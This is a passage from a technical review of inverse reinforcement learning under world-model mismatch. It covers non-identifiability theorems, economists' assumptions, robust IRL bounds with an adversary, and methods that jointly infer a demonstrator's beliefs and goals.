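Every reward function belongs to some planner-reward pair that fits, because one can always define a planner that returns π for that reward function. Observing more games would not help, since all these pairs predict the same move in every position. In this respect the problem is worse than potential shaping or redistribution, where a change in the world can distinguish the candidate reward functions.

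Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest pair of planner and reward does not single out the true one, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. A program for the true pair can be run to produce the policy. Treating that whole computation as the planner and setting the reward to zero gives a new pair whose description is at most a few instructions longer. It may well be shorter, because it only has to reproduce the person's behaviour, while a true description must also separate what they want from how they fall short.

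An observer who prefers simple explanations can also hardly tell a goal from its reverse, because reversing the reward and making the planner seek low scores instead of high ones takes only a few more instructions. Skalse and Abate describe such pairs of reward and planner as degenerate solutions that always exist when an observer learns the reward and the behavioural model together from a single stream of data and favours joint simplicity.

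This result is severe, but it assumes that the observer knows nothing about the planner. Someone watching a strong chess program usually has good reason to think it is competent, which rules out a program with no goal and one that plays badly in order to lose. Competence does not rule out a program whose goal is to make exactly the moves it makes. To rule that out, the observer also needs some idea of which goals are plausible, and can't get this from the moves.

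### Beliefs and preferences in economics

Economists reached a parallel conclusion about beliefs. Without further assumptions, an agent's choices are not enough to determine its rewards, its beliefs about transitions and its discount factor. Rawat and Rust trace this conclusion to work by Hotz and Miller in 1993, Rust in 1994, and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

Counting the unknowns suggests why an observer cannot recover the goal without the right model. With ten states and three actions, a policy contains 20 independent numbers, because the three probabilities in each state must add up to 1. A reward for each action in each state takes 30 numbers, and a transition function takes another 270. The observer would have to recover these 300 numbers, plus the discount factor, from the 20 in the policy.

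As in the closed bridge example, a flexible reward can make up for a wrong transition function, so the observer cannot rule out any transition function from choices alone. In the soft version of the Q equation, with β = 1, the reward R̂(s, a) = log π(a | s) reproduces the policy exactly, whatever transition function the observer believes in. Rawat and Rust call this the trivial estimator. If the woman takes the road on 71 per cent of mornings and the lane on 29 per cent, her rewards are −0.34 for the road and −1.24 for the lane. Under this reward, she has no interest in trains or bread and likes the road a bit more than the lane. This is a noisy version of the chess example, where the reward is for making exactly the moves the program makes. Because future value is zero under this reward, the observer would expect her to keep taking the road on 71 per cent of mornings even after she learns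 that a tree has blocked it.

Some predictions hold despite the ambiguity. Suppose the observer has the right transition function, and the city adds a toll whose cost is known in the same units as the reward. Any two rewards that differ by potential shaping still differ by the same shaping after the toll is added, so they predict the same response. A road closure changes the transitions, so the two rewards can then predict different responses. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2021) and van der Laan and colleagues (2026) that identifies other predictions the ambiguity doesn't affect.

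### Assumptions from outside the data

Few economists conclude from this that inferring preferences is hopeless. They add assumptions that the choices themselves cannot supply.

One assumption is rational expectations, which lets the researcher estimate the transition function from records of what happened and treat it as the agent's beliefs. This suits an observer whose only problem is a poor world model, provided the records include what happens after the actions an expert avoids. Records often lack this information.

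Another is to fix the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. In the example with ten states and three actions, this leaves 20 unknown rewards to match the 20 numbers in the policy, and the observer can solve for them exactly if the transition function and discount factor are known. Lee and colleagues (2026), whose work Rawat and Rust describe, studied readers of serialised fiction and assumed that giving up on a story is worth zero from then on, which seems reasonable for a reader who can simply stop. But Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even though the model still fits the behaviour perfectly. An anchor also doesn't correct a wrong transition function, so the observer still gets a wrong answer, though only one instead of many.

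Sometimes the goal is obvious and the researcher wants to know the demonstrator's beliefs. Anderson and colleagues (2025) assumed that professional tennis players want to win the game they are serving in, and used their choice of serve direction to infer how they thought each direction affected their chances. They also had to restrict the form those beliefs could take. This approach works for tennis because the rules define the reward, but it cannot help an observer who is trying to infer what the demonstrator wants.

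Armstrong and Mindermann also accept that extra assumptions can solve their problem. They call these assumptions normative, because they concern what should count as a preference and what as a mistake, and argue that observation alone cannot establish them. The pessimistic view seems right on this point, but it is still unclear how strong the assumptions must be and whether a weaker observer has good grounds for making them.

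### Restricting the possible goals

The theorems about transition functions allow any reward function, including one that assigns +10,000 to one result of a coin toss and −10,000 to the other. They are also worst-case results, showing that some goal consistent with the behaviour is badly wrong but not that a sensible algorithm would choose it. An observer who could rule out strange goals in advance might do much better.

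Skalse and Abate consider this reply. If a reward may depend on the state and action but not on the next state, no two rewards differ by S′-redistribution alone, and the proofs about wrong transition functions no longer apply. But the ambiguity can return through potential shaping, which in this class takes the form

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The transition function now appears in the formula, so rewards that are equivalent under one transition function may not be equivalent under another. In the gamble, suppose a reward that depends only on the agent's state gives +10 for passing through A and −10 for passing through B. With γ = 0.9, it adds nothing to the gamble's value when the probabilities are equal, but it adds 0.9 × (6 − 4) = 1.8 when they are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.

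Skalse and Abate therefore think that restricting the class of possible goals leaves their overall conclusion mostly unchanged. A Boltzmann-rational observer with a wrong transition function can rank policies correctly within a restricted class only if, for every goal in the class, the error affects behaviour exactly as a change in β would. The true goal must also belong to the class, and the observer may be unable to check this.

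Stricter assumptions do give positive results. Fu and colleagues (2018) developed adversarial IRL, which learns a reward and a shaping potential as separate functions. According to Rawat and Rust, Fu and colleagues proved that this method recovers the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and the reward depends only on the state. Deterministic transitions exclude the gamble. In a simulation, they disabled two legs of a four-legged robot after learning the reward. A robot trained with an earlier method, whose reward depended on the original dynamics, failed completely, while one trained with the separated reward learned to crawl. The robot could practise with its damaged body, however, so the experiment tests whether a learned goal carries over to new dynamics, not whether an observer with the wrong model of the dynamics can learn the goal.

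Many practical systems restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few features. This excludes the pair of +10 and −10 unless some feature distinguishes A from B. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) prove that in this setting, with n demonstrations, the squared error in the weights, measured along the directions that the behaviour reveals, falls in proportion to 1/n. Their result holds even when no reward in the class fits the expert perfectly, but the error is then measured from the best-fitting weights. They assume that the learner has the true transition function. An observer without it could converge just as quickly on the wrong weights.

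Limiting the size of rewards also limits the damage, because the damage in the table grows with M. If rewards must lie between −10 and 10 and the true probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499, rewards that make the gamble worth 0 at 50/50 odds can give it a true value anywhere from −0.02 to 0.02. An error this small would change the decision only if the safe alternative were worth almost exactly the same as the gamble.

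## The view that mismatch can be bounded and guarded against

Many engineers who use IRL can accept an ambiguous goal because they want a machine that does a job, and the inferred reward is only a step towards it. They call the observer the learner because it acts as well as watches. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025), which studies learners that cannot copy the expert exactly, describes the ultimate objective of IRL as finding a policy that matches the expert's performance. Its approach is to seek a policy that does well under every reward in a chosen class, so the learner doesn't need to identify the true one. A learner with the wrong transition function could then still succeed, provided the error only slightly reduces its performance in the world where it has to act.

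### Copying where the expert goes

In *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) worked out how much such an error can degrade the learner's performance. In their setting, the expert and the learner share the same states, actions, discount factor and reward function, but their transition functions differ. This is common in robotics. According to *Learning from Observation*, even two robots of the same make can differ because of a mechanical fault, a low battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load. The learner then may not be able to follow the expert's path step by step, so many methods try to match how often the expert visits each state.

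That quantity is the state occupancy, which counts later visits for less:

ρ(s) = Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in state s after t steps)

If the reward depends only on the state, the expected return is the sum of ρ(s) × R(s) over all states. Two agents with the same occupancy ρ therefore earn the same return under every such reward, including the true one that the learner doesn't know. This would fail if the expert also cared about effort, because two agents could visit the same states with different amounts of effort.

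The learner uses maximum causal entropy IRL and treats the occupancy of each state as a feature to match. It ignores the expert's actions because the same action may have a different effect in the learner's environment.

### What a mismatch can cost

For a given state and action, take the difference between the two transition probabilities of each possible next state, ignore the signs, and add the differences up. The distance d between the transition functions is the largest such sum over all states and actions. It is 0 if they are identical and 2 if some action leads to entirely different places in the two worlds. Viano and colleagues compare a learner whose expert acts in the expert's world with one whose expert acts in the learner's own world. They prove that the mismatch reduces the learner's return by at most

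γ × Rmax × d / (1 − γ)²

where Rmax is the largest size of a reward. With γ = 0.9, Rmax = 1 and d = 0.1, the bound is 9, while no policy can earn more than 10.

The square arises because the future is counted twice, first in the returns that follow each step and then in the number of steps. Returns lie between −10 and 10, so a distance of 0.1 can change the value of what follows a single step by at most 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9. The same error can recur at every step, and the discounted number of steps is 10, so the total change is at most 9.

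A loss nearly as large as this bound can occur, although the bound looks too pessimistic to be useful. Suppose an expert walks along a wet ledge, earning 1 for every step on it. Each step carries a 5 per cent chance of slipping to the bottom, where the reward is −1 for ever. The expert's return is about 3.8. The learner's ledge is dry, so the learner could walk for ever and earn 10. But to match the expert's occupancy, it has to reach the bottom just as often, which it can do only by jumping off on 5 per cent of its steps. It then also earns about 3.8, a loss of 6.2. With a slip probability of 0.5 per cent, the bound is 0.9 and the loss is 0.86.

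Viano and colleagues call their bound tight, and the ledge shows that this is right in one sense, because no smaller formula would hold for every small mismatch. But in many problems the same mismatch causes a smaller loss than it does on the ledge. In their own example, the agent makes one risky choice and then stays in a good or a bad state for ever. With d = 0.1 again, the loss is 0.9, a tenth of the bound, because the error can occur only once.

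A longer horizon makes the guarantee weaker. At γ = 0.99, the largest possible return is 100, and the bound reaches 99 when d = 0.01. A single large error also weakens the guarantee at any horizon, because d depends on the worst state and action, even one that neither agent ever visits. If an observer thinks a closed bridge is open, d = 2, and with γ = 0.9 and Rmax = 1 the bound is 180, although the returns of two policies can differ by at most 20. The guarantee is useful when the observer is slightly wrong in many places, but not when it lacks one important fact.

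It also doesn't protect against shallow planning, because the theorem assumes that the learner can compute the policy that matches the expert's occupancy. A chess spectator who knows the rules has d = 0, so the bound is 0, even if the spectator is too weak a player to compute that policy.

In the dry-ledge example, the learner's world differed from the expert's. A learner can also share the expert's world but have the wrong model of it. The same argument gives the same bound on its shortfall from the expert, but the error has a different effect. Suppose the learner's ledge is as wet as the expert's, but the learner believes it is dry. It plans to jump on 5 per cent of its steps to account for the falls it saw, and it also slips on the wet ledge. Its return is about 0.65, compared with the expert's 3.8.

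The bound doesn't conflict with Skalse and Abate's negative theorems, because it limits the return lost by copying an occupancy, not the distance between the inferred and true rewards.

### When no policy can match the expert

All of this assumes that some policy in the learner's world has the same occupancy as the expert's, but often none does. *Learning from Observation* gives the example of a robot with a low speed limit trying to imitate a faster robot.

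For a match to exist, the visits to each state must equal the visits that begin there plus the discounted visits that arrive from other states, given the learner's transition function and its choice of actions. Viano and colleagues treat these conditions as linear equations in the action frequencies and use the rank of a matrix to test whether they have a solution. The test does not check that the frequencies are nonnegative, which a match also requires.

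Their three-state example shows why this matters when the expert's and learner's worlds are swapped. The expert then always reaches the good state, while the learner's best action fails 5 per cent of the time. The equations have a solution, so the example passes the test, but the solution requires the learner to take the best action with probability 1.053 and the other with probability −0.053. No real policy reaches the good state often enough to match the expert.

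IRL can still give a sensible policy here. The learner always visits the good state less often than the expert does, so the algorithm keeps raising that state's reward, and the policy gets closer to always taking the best action. But the reward never converges, so its size doesn't measure how much the expert values the good state.

In harder problems, an impossible target can make training fail. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) tested learners on two simulated tasks in which the expert's body differed from the learner's. One expert was a running cheetah with its torso cut to half length, and the other was an ant-like robot with two legs disabled. The learner had only the expert's states and a stock of mediocre recordings from a normal body. Methods that match occupancies, or how often each state is visited, either failed to converge or stayed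 well below the expert. Their comparison between the expert and the recordings breaks down at states the recordings never visit. The paper's method encodes stretches of movement as points in a space and rewards the learner for getting closer to the expert's points, so a movement that only resembles the expert's can still earn some reward. It reached expert-level performance on both bodies.

Another approach is to leave out the parts of a demonstration that the learner can't reproduce. *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch* (Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a robot judge from its own experience which parts of a human demonstration it could reproduce. As its policy improves and it experiences more kinds of movement, it counts more of the demonstration as feasible and learns from that too. This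 needs no model of the robot's dynamics, but the robot has to practise. If the filter is used to infer a goal, it may also exclude the actions that show what the person was trying to achieve, because the robot cannot yet do them.

### An adversary at the controls

On the ledge, the learner went wrong because it could explain the expert's falls only as choices. The robust algorithm of Viano and colleagues allows for another explanation, that the expert's world has different transitions from the learner's. The algorithm starts from a set of possible worlds. In each, the transition function is a mixture of the learner's, with weight α, and some other, with weight 1 − α. If α is low enough, the set includes the expert's world. The learner then looks for a policy that would match the expert's occupancy in the worst world in the set.

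Searching through all those worlds would be hard, so the algorithm replaces them with an adversary. At each step, the learner chooses the action with probability α, and otherwise the adversary chooses the worst one available. The adversary can do slightly less harm than the worst world in the set, because it can only use actions the learner has.

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Compute how often the learner and the adversary, sharing control, visit each state.
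2. Raise the reward of states that the expert visits more often than they do, and lower it for states that the expert visits less often.
3. Find new policies for both under the revised reward. The learner maximises reward plus entropy, and the adversary minimises the same total.

Once the visits match as closely as they can, the adversary is removed and the learner acts alone. On the ledge with α = 0.95, the adversary jumps whenever it has control, which accounts for all the expert's falls, so the learner's own policy converges on walking and earns the full 10. With α = 0.98, the adversary accounts for only some of the falls, so the learner still jumps on about 3 per cent of its own steps and earns 5.7.

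The right strength for the adversary, 1 − α, is generally about half the distance between the two transition functions. Viano and colleagues prove that in their three-state example this choice removes the loss, while the standard method's loss grows in proportion to d.

Their general guarantee is much less encouraging. It adds 2 × (1 − α) × Rmax / (1 − γ)² to the earlier bound, so with d = 0.1 and α = 0.95 the robust learner could lose up to 19, compared with 9 for the standard one. When no policy can match the expert, a suitable α gives the robust method the better bound. Otherwise, only examples and experiments support using the adversary.

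It cannot handle the closed bridge either. The distance there is 2, and half of that is 1, so α would have to be 0. The adversary would then make every move, and the demonstrations would not affect the learner's own policy.

### Grid worlds and simulated robots

Viano and colleagues tested the algorithm on four grid worlds with a separate reward for every cell, and on a fifth where the reward depended on the distance to coloured objects and a neural network had to learn it. In every world, each move had a small probability, called the noise, of landing the agent in a random cell instead of the intended one. The expert's noise ranged from 0 to 0.2 and the learner's from 0 to 0.1, so the distance between their worlds reached nearly 0.4. The researchers scored each learned policy in the learner's world using the true reward.

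The standard method's performance fell as the expert's world became noisier than the learner's. The robust method's performance fell much less and sometimes came close to that of a policy computed from the true reward. It did slightly worse than the standard method in some cases where the expert's world was less noisy than the learner's, such as when the learner's noise was 0.1 and the expert's was 0. In those cases, the adversary represents hazards that the expert never faced, and the learner becomes too cautious.

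That exception matters for a weaker observer. The adversary can only account for a demonstrator doing worse than the observer thinks possible, so it doesn't cover cases where the demonstrator does better because it has a skill or route that the observer's model lacks.

The published comparison also used the best of four values of α for each learner. On the first grid, the best values were 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9 for learners with noise of 0, 0.05 and 0.1. These agree closely with the rule of half the distance when it is applied to the noisiest expert. An engineer with a rough idea of the expert's dynamics could therefore have chosen them in advance, but without that idea, the engineer would have had to try several values and score the results, which requires the true reward. It is safer to err on the side of a strong adversary, because one that is too strong usually reduces performance only slightly,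 while with one that is too weak, performance declines in proportion to the mismatch, as it does with the standard method.

A version for continuous movement also beat its standard counterpart on a continuous grid, averaged over five runs. In *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022) then moved to simulated robots and a setting closer to that of an observer with a wrong world model. The expert acted in a "real" environment, while the learner trained in a simulator with either the wrong robot mass or the wrong joint friction. A classifier learned to distinguish the expert's pairs of successive states from the learner's, and its output served as the learner's cost function. An adversary again took some of the actions. The team then tested the learner in the expert's environment without further training.

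With a suitable α, the robust policies transferred better than those of the standard method. However, the researchers needed some access to the real environment to choose α, because the demonstrations and the faulty simulator were not enough on their own. In practice, this access may be a few test runs, far fewer than training there would require.

*When Dynamics Shift, Robust Task Inference Wins* (Agrawal, Jain and Nayyar, 2026) applies the worst-case idea to behaviour foundation models. Such a model first learns many behaviours from exploratory data, without being given a task. Task inference then uses a few demonstrations to find a task vector, a short list of numbers that makes the model behave like the demonstrator. The robust version picks the vector with the smallest imitation error under the worst change in dynamics within a set limit.

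The simpler algorithm is derived from a bound on how far such a change can shift the expert's occupancy. For γ = 0.9 and a distance of 0.1, up to 45 per cent of the expert's discounted time could move to other states. Multiplying that shift by 20, the difference between the best and worst returns, gives 9 again. The simpler algorithm guards against any shift of that size, including some that no change in the world could produce. A more elaborate algorithm considers only shifts that the expert's policy could produce under some transition function.

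The researchers tested both algorithms on twelve tasks with a simulated walker, a four-legged robot and a cheetah, using four demonstrations per task and changing properties such as gravity, body mass and motor strength. The more elaborate algorithm generally did best and the non-robust version worst, and the gap widened as the changes grew. Finding the task vector took 10 minutes with the more elaborate algorithm, 5 with the simpler one and 1 without robustness. Two earlier robust methods, which learn each task from scratch, needed more than five hours, but the shorter times exclude the foundation model's initial training. That training also needs a lot of data. The methods showed no clear difference with 100,000 recorded transitions, and a consistent one appeared only at a million.

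A jumping task also showed a tradeoff between robustness and performance under normal conditions. A narrow limit on the changes gave the highest returns on normal ground, but performance dropped sharply when the ground became softer or stiffer. A wide limit gave slightly lower returns on normal ground, but performance declined more gradually as the ground changed.

These are good results for a robot whose surroundings may change after it has learned a task, but weaker evidence about an observer that misunderstands what it is watching. The demonstrations came from the environment in which the model had trained, and a pretrained model of the same kind produced them, so the demonstrator was no more capable than the observer.

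### Whether success shows that the learner found the goal

A policy can do well even when the learner has not found the expert's goal, as the ledge example shows. With α = 1, the learner fits the expert's falls exactly by assuming a dislike of the bottom moderate enough that a noisy agent would jump on 5 per cent of its steps. With α = 0.98, it fits them just as exactly by assuming a stronger dislike and an adversary that causes some of the falls. The demonstrations cannot show which explanation is right, so the learner's estimate of how much the expert minds falling depends on α, which an engineer chose.

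Viano and colleagues acknowledge that a learner under mismatch may not recover the expert's true intention and that the reward weights are not unique. They would probably reply that this does no harm, because they judge a learner by its return under the true reward. Matching the expert's occupancy already secures that return, so choosing among the candidate rewards would not improve the robot's performance.

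This reply seems right for a robot that repeats a task under stable conditions. It is weaker once the world changes, as when the traveller's bridge reopens, because the guarantee bounds only the loss relative to the expert's reward before the change. The engineer can collect new demonstrations and train again, but someone who wants to predict what the expert will do needs to know the expert's goal.

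## The view that the demonstrator's world model should be inferred along with its goal

An observer that needs the goal itself can treat the demonstrator's world model as a second unknown. It looks for the reward function and transition function that together best explain the demonstrator's behaviour, rather than assuming that the demonstrator plans with the observer's own transition function.

Write T_A for the transition function the demonstrator plans with. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each pair:

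P(R, T_A | data) ∝ P(R) × P(T_A) × P(a₁ | s₁, R, T_A) × P(a₂ | s₂, R, T_A) × …

The four-row table for the closed bridge was a small case of this, with two goals and two world models. Real problems have far more of both, and a flexible reward and a flexible T_A can each explain almost any behavior. The methods below differ mainly in what they use to distinguish the reward from T_A.

### Estimating both from the same demonstrations

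Herman and colleagues look for the single most likely set of values. Each recorded step, from state s through action a to the next state s′, adds two terms to the log-likelihood:

log π(a | s; R, T_A) + log T(s′ | s, a)

The first term measures how well the reward and the believed dynamics predict the choice, and the second measures how well the real dynamics T predict what happened next. The algorithm starts with a rough estimate of the dynamics from the recorded transitions and solves the soft Q equation. It then calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the likelihood, adjusts the parameters and repeats.

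The first term lets the observer learn about transitions that nobody made. An expert who always walks around a wood either dislikes woods or expects slow progress in them, and the expert's other choices may help show which.

The researchers tested this on grids made from two satellite images. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 on open ground and 0.3 in forest, so the walker had to weigh shortcuts through the trees against longer, more reliable routes. Its reward depended on how bright a cell was, which favoured roads, and on whether the cell was the goal. The joint method predicted the walker's behaviour better than maximum causal entropy IRL with dynamics estimated from the recorded transitions alone, and needed far fewer demonstrations. It also did better when the researchers applied the learned reward and dynamics to the second image.

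The set-up made the problem easier in two ways. First, all forest cells shared one set of transition probabilities and all open cells another, so the transition model had only 45 parameters and the reward had two. With five actions, each state adds four independent numbers to the policy, so 12 states supply 48 numbers for 47 unknowns. That doesn't guarantee a unique answer, but it is much better than 20 numbers for 300 unknowns. Second, the researchers assumed that the expert knew the true dynamics, so T_A and T were the same function and both terms helped to estimate it. The experiment therefore doesn't test inference from mistaken experts. It does resemble the case of a weaker observer, because the expert knew the dynamics and the learner had only a few transitions from which to estimate them.

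### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

In *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) studied demonstrators whose beliefs are wrong. Their observer first watches a person do tasks whose goals it knows, and infers the transition function under which the person's actions make sense. It then keeps that function fixed while inferring the person's goals in new tasks. Their algorithm could in principle learn without known goals, but they found that this usually made the correct dynamics too difficult to learn.

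The bridge example shows how much a known goal can help. Suppose the observer once sees the traveller take the river path when she is late for a meeting, and so certainly wants only to arrive. She would take the path with probability 0.018 if she thought the bridge was open and 1 if she thought it was closed, so the observer's probability that she thinks it is closed rises from 5 per cent to 75 per cent. When she takes the path again on an ordinary day, the probability that she likes scenery is only 6 per cent, compared with 41 per cent without the earlier trip.

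One known task may not be enough to identify T_A, though. If the only task is to reach a particular target, T_A could make every action lead straight there, and then any behaviour would look sensible. Tasks with different targets make such a T_A harder to fit, because the same T_A has to explain behaviour on all of them. Reddy and colleagues also tried an "action intent prior", which restricts T_A to outcomes that some available action could produce. This allows for a user who confuses the left thruster with the right one, but not for one who believes a thruster would move the craft instantly to the target.

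In simulated grid worlds, the inferred dynamics became more accurate as the number of training tasks grew. The prior helped when the user's beliefs were similar to the real dynamics. In a separate test, IRL failed to learn the rewards of misguided users when it used the real dynamics, but succeeded when it used the inferred beliefs. A variant of Herman and colleagues' joint method beat a random policy but did much worse than the two-stage method. Reddy and colleagues connect this gap with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The known-goal tasks probably also contributed to it.

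Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Each of nine landing sites served as a task with a known goal. The players often crashed, as though they underestimated gravity, and the physics that best explained their play was slower than the real game's. An assistant used the inferred physics to work out where a player expected each action to take the craft, then chose the action that would bring it closest to that point in the real game. With its help, the players landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less. On a seven-point scale, their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

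This is good evidence that the inferred physics was useful, but nobody could compare it with what the players believed. A model with slower physics might partly reflect the players' slow reactions. Reddy and colleagues point out that people who know the real dynamics may plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too demanding. Their method also relied on small models, with at most seven dynamics parameters in the continuous tasks, and they expect larger models to need better constraints.

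A mathematical result shows how much known goals can reveal about a capable agent. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider an agent that accepts any goal made up of at most n sub-goals. Its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. They prove that an observer can recover each transition probability P from the agent's policy with an error of at most

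√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Their algorithm gives the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, and the agent's choice indicates which goal it is more likely to achieve. If P is 0.5, the choices of an optimal agent that can handle 51 sub-goals reveal P to within 0.1. The choices of an agent that is optimal only for immediate outcomes may reveal nothing about P. General agents are not equally good at all tasks, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) studies how to recover one transition at a time.

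### A prior on how much the expert knows

An observer often can't set the demonstrator any tasks. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Wei and colleagues, relies instead on a prior about how accurate the expert's world model is. The method looks for the R and T_A that maximise the average over recorded steps of

log π(a | s; R, T_A) + λ × log T_A(s′ | s, a)

This resembles Herman and colleagues' formula, except that here both terms contain the expert's model. When λ is near zero, the expert's beliefs can be almost anything that explains its choices, but when λ is large, they must also predict the recorded transitions well.

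A large λ has the side effect of making the learner cautious. In the soft equations, log π(a | s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the value of being in state s. Q consists of the immediate reward plus the discounted value that the expert expects from the next state. If T_A is accurate where the expert goes, that expected value cancels on average with V at the next step, much as the potentials cancelled in reward shaping. Over a whole discounted journey, what remains is

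(the expert's total reward) − V(s₀)

V(s₀) is the total reward the learner could expect from the start if the world worked as T_A describes, including the bonus for randomness. The algorithm maximizes this difference, which means making V(s₀) small. The recorded transitions limit how much T_A can change where there is data, so the algorithm makes the predicted outcomes elsewhere as bad as possible. The learner then plans as if the worst case will happen wherever it lacks data.

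If nobody has recorded a crossing, this method would tend to make the closed bridge look like a bad route. That happens to be right, but the method would do the same to an open bridge that the traveller avoided to take a more scenic route. The method is a sensible way to act under ignorance, but the observer can't learn from it what is wrong with the bridge.

Wei and colleagues tested different values of λ on a five-by-five grid with the goal in one corner. The correct reward estimate would give that corner a probability of 1, but theirs gave it 0.21 with λ = 0.001, 0.43 with λ = 0.5 and 0.41 with λ = 10. The weakest prior, which they compare to Herman and colleagues' method, also produced many impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal. A false belief that actions lead towards the goal therefore explained some of the behaviour that the reward should have explained.

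They then tested two versions of the method on a simulated cheetah, hopper and walker in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. For each body they used three sets of recorded transitions, with ten expert demonstrations and a strong prior. Their methods did best in six of the nine settings and nearly matched the best in two. The methods clearly lost in one cheetah setting, where the recordings covered much less of the expert's behaviour. Wei and colleagues suspect that planning for the worst case was too conservative in that setting. The version that followed the full formula usually scored higher than the simplified one, but its training was less stable. The scores measure how well the bodies moved, not whether the inferred goals or beliefs were right.

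### Which of the two is mistaken

Reddy and colleagues built their method for people with mistaken beliefs. They assume that the observer already knows the real dynamics or learns them separately, so they treat any difference between the observer's model and the user's as the user's error. Wei and colleagues note that earlier work used joint inference to understand human biases. Herman and colleagues suggest that comparing the expert's beliefs with the real dynamics could produce policies that outperform the expert.

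The probability of the demonstrator's choices depends only on the reward R and the demonstrator's transition model T_A, so the observer can use those choices to infer that T_A differs from its own model, but not which model is right. If the bridge is open and the traveller wrongly believes it is closed, she takes the river path with probability 1, just as she would if she were right. Her recorded transitions don't show which model is right either, because she never goes near the bridge. An observer whose own model is wrong can therefore use the same methods and formula.

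An assistant that infers the traveller's world model must still decide whether to trust it over its own map. If it trusts its own map, it will conclude that she is wrong and send her to the bridge. If it adopts her model, it will leave her on the river path and correct its map. Suppose the path takes 7 steps, and the bridge route takes 3 if the bridge is open and 11 if she finds it closed and has to turn back. Sending her to the bridge is then better only if the bridge is more likely open than closed. The assistant can't infer that probability from her choices without some idea of how reliable her beliefs are.

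The same question arises with the professional tennis players whose beliefs economists inferred from their serves. According to Rawat and Rust, Anderson and colleagues argue that the players' suboptimal serves result from distorted beliefs. But a server who had noticed that an opponent was limping might also correctly depart from the strategy that looks best from the records.

The output of Richens and colleagues' algorithm depends on what the observer assumes about the agent. If the agent performs nearly as well as possible in the real world, the algorithm returns an approximation of the real transition function. If the observer assumes only that the agent acts nearly optimally by its own model, the algorithm returns that model, whether or not it is accurate. The observer must still decide when an expert's model should replace its own.

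A prior that helps when the user is confused can mislead an observer that knows less than the demonstrator. The action intent prior limits T_A to outcomes that the observer thinks are possible. If the demonstrator knows of a ferry that the observer has never heard of, this prior excludes the correct model, and the observer may again mistake the demonstrator's knowledge for an odd preference. The prior used by Wei and colleagues is safer here because it ties T_A to recorded transitions, which can contradict the observer's beliefs.

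Joint inference does not help an observer whose only weakness is shallow planning. In chess, an observer who cannot see that a sacrifice will pay off might suppose that the player expects the opponent to overlook the piece. The observer would then be wrong about the player's beliefs instead of the player's preferences. If the observer held T_A fixed, joint inference would add nothing.

### Other ways to separate beliefs from rewards

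Economists have looked for restrictions under which both an agent's goal and its beliefs can be inferred from its choices. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021), a survey, describes a result by An, Hu and Xiao for decisions with a fixed end. They assume that the rewards and the transition probabilities stay the same over time. In the last period the agent has no future to consider, so its choices reflect only immediate rewards. In earlier periods its choices also reflect where it expects its actions to lead, so the change in its behaviour as the end approaches is evidence about its beliefs. Without a fixed end, An, Hu and Xiao need a stronger assumption, that the agent has correct beliefs about one of the state variables. If the observer's own model of that variable were wrong, the error would carry over into the result.

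Sometimes an observer can infer one part of the goal more fully than another. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) studies people for whom acquiring information is costly. In the benchmark case, which leaves out unobserved differences in taste, if people start with false beliefs that the researcher doesn't know, the researcher can still recover one component of utility from their choices, but only certain features of another. A researcher who knows the whole utility function can recover the beliefs too.

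Knowing the goal doesn't always reveal the whole world model, however. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and whose goal is the best average outcome. In the recorded data, the first treatment succeeds 40 per cent of the time and the second 60 per cent. Blood pressure also affects the outcome, and the AI must now treat patients whose blood pressure another drug has changed. Two models of the underlying causes fit the records exactly. Under one, the success rates for these patients are 20 and 80 per cent, so the AI should choose the second treatment. Under the other, they are 80 and 40 per cent, so it should choose the first. An observer who knows the AI's goal and has unlimited records still can't tell which model it uses.

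### Recent work on beliefs about the situation

Much of the joint inference published in 2025 and 2026 concerns beliefs about the current state, such as where an object is, rather than beliefs about how actions work. Beliefs about the state are easier to constrain because they depend on what the agent could have observed. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) infers an agent's goal and its changing beliefs together from its actions. It sums over the possible states of the world and includes how likely the agent would be to hold each belief in each state. An observer could use this link between beliefs and the world to treat a surprising action as evidence about the world as well as the agent, but the link is missing when T_A can be anything.

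Other methods use language models to make this kind of inference practical. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) compares combinations of goals and beliefs, using a language model to estimate how likely each action would be under each combination. *AutoToM* (2025) also automatically chooses which mental variables to include and revises its model of the agent as needed. Both still need a good estimate of what someone with a given goal and belief would do. If the language model can't follow a demonstrator's plan, it may give a good move a low probability under the true goal.

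Joint inference remains difficult when rewards are more complicated. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents from fixed recordings, first estimates the agents' beliefs from their behaviour and then infers rewards given those beliefs. *MA-UITD* leaves inferring internal beliefs and rewards jointly to future work. It also warns that in states far from those recorded, the estimated rewards depend largely on the method's built-in assumptions.

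## The view that an expert's choices should correct the observer's world model

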